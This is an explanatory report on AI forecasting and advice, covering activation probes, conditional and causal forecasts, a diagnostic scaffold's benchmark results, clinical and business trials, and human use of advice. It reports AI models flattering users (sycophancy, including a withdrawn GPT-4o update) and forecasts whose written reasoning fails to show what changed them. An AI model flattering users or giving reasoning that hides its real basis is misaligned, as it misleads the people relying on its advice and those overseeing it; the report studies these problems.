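Sarfati and colleagues trained classifiers on the internal activity of three models. The classifiers' probabilities were better calibrated than those the models stated. One of the models, Eternis-Forecaster 8B, is a version of Qwen3-8B trained with reinforcement learning to forecast, but it was still overconfident.

A model computes thousands of internal numbers, called activations, for each piece of text it reads or writes. The classifiers, known as probes, use these activations to predict whether the model's answer is right. The simplest probe averages each activation over the text and takes a weighted sum of the averages. Training a probe does not change the model.

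The other two models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air, are general-purpose. For each, the researchers trained a probe on about 12,000 answers and tested it on about 3,000 others.

The probe's better calibration could come from its training rather than from better probabilities inside the model. The probe learned from thousands of answers marked right or wrong, so it could correct general overconfidence as a recalibration formula would. A fair test compares the probe with the model's stated confidence after recalibration on the same answers. If the probe also separates right answers from wrong ones better than the recalibrated confidence does, the activations contain information that the stated confidence lacks.

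Other tests suggest that the model's written reasoning does not fully explain its forecasts. When Sarfati and colleagues removed a news article that had strongly influenced a forecast, the reasoning stayed the same in 23% of cases even though the forecast changed. Changes in the forecasts correlated at 0.22 with changes in the written reasoning and at 0.57 with changes in the probes' activity. When the researchers added fabricated articles, the reasoning failed to show their influence in only 2.9% of cases.

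In a larger, 32-billion-parameter version of the model, the answer and confidence were mostly settled before the model wrote any reasoning. Reasoning improved accuracy only slightly. The researchers cut the generated text by 30% to 47%, without losing accuracy, by stopping the reasoning short on questions where the model's early answers agreed.

Probes require access to a model's activations, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer to customers. A ministry could therefore use probes only with an open model, and would need a record of past forecasts and outcomes to train them.

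## Studies of AI advice on decisions

With a well-calibrated forecast, the ministry knows how likely bread prices are to jump, but it still has to decide what to do. Researchers have tested AI advice on decisions in medicine, business, research and personal life, and how much general capability helps differs between these fields. On difficult diagnoses, leading models achieved most of the accuracy without any scaffold. On predicting which research idea would work, strong general models did no better than chance, while a model trained for the task did much better. In personal advice, how much models flatter users has depended heavily on what developers reward in training.

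### What advice needs beyond a forecast

Suppose the ministry is equally likely to cut its wheat tariff or leave it alone, and a forecaster correctly gives a 30% chance that bread prices will jump. The chance could be 20% with the cut and 40% without it, or the reverse. Both cases average 30%, so even a perfect forecast of the overall chance doesn't show which option is better. To choose, the ministry needs a conditional forecast, which estimates what will happen if a particular condition holds.

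Even an accurate conditional forecast can point the wrong way. Alexander gives the example of a party that wins an election because the economy is already bad. A bad economy would then tend to follow that party's victories, even if its policies did no harm. Tariff cuts could have the same problem if the ministry mostly makes them after poor harvests:

| Harvest (each half of years) | Chance of a price jump with the cut | Chance without it | How often the ministry cuts |
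|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 50% | 60% | 80% |
| Good | 5% | 10% | 20% |

The cut lowers the risk of a price jump after both good and poor harvests. But four-fifths of cuts follow poor harvests, when prices are more likely to jump, so prices jump in 41% of years with a cut and 20% of years without one. A forecaster who reported these two figures would be perfectly calibrated, but a ministry that relied on them would reject a policy that works. Good advice requires a causal forecast, which estimates how much the cut itself changes the risk.

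Experts who spoke to Alexander suggested building causal forecasts from many conditional ones. The forecaster would estimate the risk for every combination of harvest, war, exchange rate and so on, then compare combinations that differ only in the tariff. Ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human team but manageable for an AI system. At least one company does something similar, though no one has studied how well it works.

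The right choice also depends on the ministry's aims. Suppose a price jump does $200 million of harm and the cut costs $12 million in lost revenue. After a poor harvest, the cut lowers the risk by 10 percentage points, which prevents an expected $20 million of harm, so it is worth making. After a good harvest, it lowers the risk by 5 points and prevents an expected $10 million of harm, so it is not worth making. If the ministry put the harm at $100 million, the cut would not be worth making after either harvest, even with the same probabilities.

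An adviser should also know what to find out before a decision is made. A survey is worth nothing if its results could not change the decision. If the ministry has to decide before it knows how the harvest will turn out, cutting every year gains $3 million a year on average compared with never cutting. If it knew how the harvest had turned out and cut only after poor harvests, it would gain $4 million, so a harvest survey is worth up to $1 million a year.

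### How well AI systems answer conditional questions

The best AI systems now roughly match expert forecasters on standard questions, but earlier systems did worse on conditional ones. According to Alexander, the earlier systems did not seem to fully understand conditional questions.

The experts Alexander interviewed doubted that the next generation of models would solve the problem at once, as it might if the problem were only a misunderstanding. They would not guess whether current systems do better or worse than an average intelligent person. The Forecasting Research Institute is working on a benchmark that should give a better measure within a few months. FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic already sell conditional forecasts, so the ministry could buy them before anyone has measured how accurate they are.

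The quality of AI advice on a decision is difficult to measure because only one option is carried out. Once a ministry has cut a tariff, no one can observe what bread would have cost otherwise. Prediction markets on conditional questions are rare, partly because they have to refund every bet if the condition isn't met. The same problem limits targeted training, since outcome-based reinforcement learning needs outcomes and the news contains none for the options that governments rejected.

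Researchers can use simulated worlds to see outcomes that they cannot observe in real decisions. In the strategy game Freeciv, they can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on many times to measure the change's true effect. The Institute is using this method to compare ordinary, conditional and causal forecasts. More capable models did better on CivWorldBench, a similar test, which is some evidence that causal judgement improves with general capability, though from a low level. However, the models also differed in their training.

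### Diagnosis with and without a scaffold

Medicine has the most detailed comparison of plain models with the same models in a scaffold. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83% of a set of very hard cases, compared with 36% for physicians who could use reference materials. Physicians without those materials got 22% right, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).

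An earlier version of the study, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), describes the test, which turns 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulations. The doctor or AI starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions, orders tests and commits to a diagnosis. A language model with access to the full case file gives only the information requested, and invents plausible results for tests that the published case doesn't mention. Another model grades the diagnosis.

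The test therefore covers choosing what to find out as well as using the evidence. Each case also has an estimated cost, based on US prices for the tests plus $300 for each doctor's visit.

MAI-DxO is a scaffold that works with many models and has one model play five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, and the second picks up to three tests that would best distinguish between them. The third argues against the leading diagnosis, the fourth looks for cheaper tests, and the fifth checks the others' work for errors. The panel then decides whether to ask more questions, order tests or give a diagnosis.

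DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026) gives the results for GPT-5 on the hard cases:

| Who made the diagnosis | Accuracy | Estimated cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians with reference materials | about 36% | $4,725 |
| GPT-5 alone | 78.9% | $8,409 |
| GPT-5 in MAI-DxO | 83.2% | $5,430 |
| GPT-5 in MAI-DxO with a budget | 80.9% | $2,241 |

GPT-5 alone accounts for about 43 points of the 47-point gap between the physicians and the full system. The scaffold added only 4 points, or 13 of 304 cases. Readers of the headline result could easily credit the scaffold's panel of five doctors with an advantage that came almost entirely from the underlying model.

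The scaffold affected cost much more than accuracy. With a budget, the system was slightly more accurate than GPT-5 alone and spent 73% less. GPT-5's weakness as an adviser was therefore mostly in choosing what to find out, and measuring accuracy alone would not have shown this.

Nori and colleagues found the same weakness in OpenAI's o3. By itself, o3 tended to order tests that were reasonable for the diagnosis it currently suspected, rather than those that would reduce uncertainty most per dollar. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. o3 suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and gave the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. When run in MAI-DxO, o3 considered poisons that a patient might find in a hospital and asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests. It reached the right diagnosis for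 $795.

### Whether stronger models gain less from the scaffold

If judgement comes with general capability, the benefit of MAI-DxO should shrink as models improve. Nori and colleagues found that it raised accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points, and by more for weaker models. The gains for o3 and o4-mini, two of the strongest models they tested, were not statistically significant, although costs fell sharply for both. Newer results make the pattern less clear. The o3 figures below come from the 2025 version, and those for Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.5 come from Сизов (2026), in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*.

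| Model | Accuracy alone | Accuracy in MAI-DxO | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | almost 69% | about 42% |
| o3 | 78.6% | 81.9% | 15% |
| GPT-5 | 78.9% | 83.2% | 20% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72% | almost 87% | about 53% |

The first three rows fit the prediction, but GPT-5.5 does not. It is newer than GPT-5, yet it scored lower without the scaffold and gained more than three times as many points with it. Microsoft's researchers say that gains shrink as accuracy approaches its maximum. That can't explain the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, because the scaffold also removed a much larger share of GPT-5.5's errors.

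GPT-5.5 may have stopped investigating too early when used alone, and the panel may have made it continue. The plain models in the 2025 version had a prompt of only a few lines, so a more careful prompt might have achieved some of the same gain. Chance may also have contributed, since the two models' scores when used alone differ by only about 21 cases.

The choice of model still mattered more than the scaffold. MAI-DxO raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score by about 22 points, but GPT-5 scored about 10 points higher than that without the scaffold.

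On more typical cases, the scaffold hardly helped. The *Science* study added 325 emergency patients, and MAI-DxO diagnosed about 80% of them correctly, compared with 47% for physicians. Сизов reports that GPT-5 had nearly the same accuracy and cost on these cases with or without the scaffold. GPT-5.5 scored about 85% either way, so advice on ordinary cases improved with a newer model rather than with the scaffold.

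None of these comparisons isolates scale. In the 2025 version, GPT-4o got 49.3% of the hard cases right and o3 got 78.6%, but OpenAI had trained o3, unlike GPT-4o, to reason at length. The plain reasoning models also ordered more tests. GPT-4o spent $2,745 per case and o3 spent $7,850, so some of o3's advantage came from having more evidence. Nori and colleagues suggest that general post-training leaves models with habits that suit ordinary chat better than diagnosis, and that MAI-DxO may override them. They did not test this by comparing one model before and after post-training.

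### What the simulations leave out

Every patient in the hard cases was seriously ill, so the test doesn't measure how often a system would wrongly diagnose a healthy person with a disease. The physicians worked alone, whereas in practice they would refer such patients to specialists. In the 2025 version, 17 of the 21 physicians were in primary care, and the best of them diagnosed only 41% of cases correctly. The test compares an AI system that has broad knowledge of every specialty with doctors who aren't expected to have it.

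The simulation seems sound. Physicians reviewed 508 of the information model's replies, flagged eight as possibly inappropriate, and concluded that none had given away a diagnosis. The results are also unlikely to come from models remembering the cases. MAI-DxO did about as well on the 56 most recent cases as on the others, and most of those 56 were published after the models' training data ended.

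EconoTimes points out that the scores don't show whether patients would be better off. Microsoft plans a study at a Boston hospital in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO, and researchers will compare its assessments with those of the patients' doctors.

Other tests found an advantage for models trained to reason. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes a study in *Science* in which an OpenAI reasoning model matched and often outperformed doctors and the older GPT-4. The test covered diagnoses and decisions about patients' care, and included real emergency cases at several stages from arrival to admission. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) identifies the model as o1 and suggests using such models for second opinions, especially early on, when information is limited.

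Another study also found models weakest at early decisions. Researchers at Mass General Brigham gave 21 general-purpose models 29 cases in stages. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*, all the models reached the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time but did poorly at differential diagnosis, which means listing the conditions that could explain the symptoms so far. Doctors use that list to decide which tests to order, so a model can be very good at final diagnosis and still give poor advice earlier in the case.

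HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* reports on a study that combined five skills into one score, which ranged from 0.64 for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 0.78 for Grok 4. The score is the area of a five-sided chart, so it exaggerates differences in accuracy. A model equally accurate at all five skills would need about 80% accuracy to score 0.64 and 88% to score 0.78. Reasoning models did better than the others, but models had improved only modestly over the years.

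### Advice to clinicians in Nairobi

Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, worked with OpenAI to test AI advice in real patient visits. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) describes the trial, which covered 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Some clinicians, chosen at random, had a tool based on GPT-4o that checked their notes during the visit and warned them of possible mistakes.

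Independent physicians then reviewed a sample of the visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Patients' own reports of recovery did not differ significantly between the groups. The errors may have been too minor to affect recovery, or perhaps most patients would have recovered anyway.

GPT-4o was far from the strongest model available when the results came out, so useful advice did not require the most capable model. The tool left every decision to the clinician and interrupted only when it detected a problem. Its value also depended on how staff responded to its warnings. At first, clinicians with the tool left about as many serious warnings unresolved as it would have given the clinicians without it. That number fell substantially after managers began coaching them and tracking how they used the tool.

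The trial compared one tool with no tool, so it can't show whether a stronger model or a specially trained one would have prevented more errors. OpenAI also had an interest in a good result, although it did not hand-pick the clinicians who received the tool.

### Business advice in Kenya

An earlier Kenyan trial had a less encouraging result. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues gave a random half of 640 small-business owners access through WhatsApp to an adviser based on GPT-4. On average, the adviser had no significant effect on how well their businesses did.

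The average combined opposite results from two groups. Owners whose businesses had been doing well before the trial improved by about 15%, while those whose businesses had been doing badly did about 8% worse. Both groups had the same model, so its quality can't explain the difference. Otis and colleagues initially suggested that struggling owners had asked for help with harder problems.

The adviser also lacked information that a human consultant would have collected. For example, cutting prices to increase sales may help a shop with high margins but ruin one with low margins. A model that answers without asking about margins gives both shops the same advice. In medicine, MAI-DxO addresses this weakness by making the model investigate first, but the business trial did not include a version that did so.

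The trial used GPT-4, a model from 2023, and is now mainly of historical interest. It compared owners who had GPT-4 as an adviser with owners who had no AI adviser, so it can't show whether a more capable model would have helped the struggling owners or whether an adviser trained on the results of past business decisions would have done better.

### Predicting which research idea will work

The best evidence for targeted training comes from advice to AI researchers. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Wen, Si and colleagues asked models to predict which of two research ideas would do better on a given benchmark. A laboratory could use such predictions to decide which experiment to run first.

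In one study, researchers collected pairs of ideas from published papers, along with each idea's results. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on about 6,000 pairs and gave it a tool for finding relevant papers. On 1,585 pairs published after the model's training data ended, the system picked the idea with the better results 77% of the time. Leading general models, including o3, did no better than chance, even when given the same papers.

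In a smaller test on language-processing ideas, the trained system got 64.4% right and a group of human experts got 48.9%. The system also got 63.6% right on unpublished ideas, so it was not just recognising ideas that later became well known.

General capability was clearly not enough here. o3 was a stronger reasoner than GPT-4.1 and had the same evidence, so its failure was in reporting, which training largely corrected. The result fits the earlier finding that a small model trained to sort research ideas was much better calibrated than leading models without that training. But the study did not train models of several sizes, so it can't show whether a larger model would have gained more from the same examples. The general models it tested also date from 2025, and newer versions may do better than chance.

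The ministry may find this success hard to repeat. Researchers often test both ideas on the same benchmark, so each training example shows how both options turned out. The ministry's records cover only the options it chose, so a model trained on them could learn the same misleading pattern as in the harvest example.

### Flattery in personal advice

A model can also give bad advice because it agrees with the user too readily, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. For example, someone who describes a quarrel and asks "Was I right?" may get a "yes" whatever they did. A ministry that reveals which policy its minister prefers could likewise get advice that favours that policy whatever its merits.

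Early comparisons within model families suggest that greater size made flattery worse. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez and colleagues asked Anthropic models for their opinions after a user had stated a view. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, matched the user's view more than 90% of the time on questions about philosophy and language research. Smaller models did so less often, and training on human feedback did not remove the tendency.

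*Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei et al., 2023) found a similar trend in Google's PaLM models. Sycophancy increased as the models grew from 8 to 62 billion parameters, and again at 540 billion. A small amount of further training reduced it, using artificial examples in which the user's opinion had no bearing on the right answer. These are among the few studies of advice that vary model size within one family, but their models are now several generations old.

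A more recent case shows how strongly training affects flattery. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model excessively agreeable, though the model's general capability had hardly changed. OpenAI later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened the training signal that had limited flattery.

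When training GPT-5, OpenAI scored responses for flattery and used the scores as a reward. On OpenAI's own test, which used prompts designed to provoke flattery, the share of flattering replies fell from 14.5% to less than 6%. GPT-5 was also a more capable model, so this comparison alone can't show whether the targeted training or the greater capability caused the drop. Together with the GPT-4o episode and Wei and colleagues' experiment, it suggests that the training did.

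Users' preference for flattering advice makes sycophancy harder to fix. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, those who received flattering advice about a personal conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated the advice more highly and were more willing to use the model again.

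Training on user ratings therefore tends to reward flattery, however capable the model is. The ministry could reduce the risk by describing its options neutrally or by asking for the best case against each one.

### What people do with good advice

Better advice improves decisions only if people use it well. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Schoenegger, Park and colleagues gave 991 people six forecasting questions and an AI assistant they could consult. Some people's assistant was instructed to reason like a superforecaster. Others had one instructed to be overconfident and neglect how often similar events had happened. A control group had an older, weaker model that gave no forecasts.

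An AI assistant with good instructions and one with bad instructions both made people's forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate than the control group's. Because the gains were similar, much of the benefit may have come from discussing the question or learning relevant facts. Without one unusual question that heavily affected the results, the gains were 41% with the good instructions and 29% with the bad ones, which suggests that the quality of advice did matter. That comparison was not planned in advance, so it is weaker evidence.

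The two assistants used the same model and differed only in their instructions. The control group's assistant was less capable and did not give forecasts, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from a more capable model.

People can also fail to benefit from a model that performs well alone. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems. Three language models given the descriptions directly identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same models identified one in less than 34.5% of cases, no better than people who used whatever other sources they liked. Some of those who consulted the models left out important symptoms, and others did not take up a correct suggestion.

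In that study, making the model better at answering complete descriptions could have raised its own score by at most about 5 points. The score was about 60 points lower when people used the model than when it answered alone. Training the model to ask for missing symptoms might have narrowed that gap, as might teaching people what to tell it. The coaching in Nairobi took the second approach and improved results without any change to the model.

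Getting good advice too easily may also have a drawback. Harford argues that forecasting is often valuable because experts and decision-makers have to think through the possibilities together. He cites research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues, which found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation. If the ministry's staff only read an AI system's forecast, they would lose that benefit, even if the forecast was more accurate than their own. They could keep some of it by writing down their own forecasts before looking at the system's.
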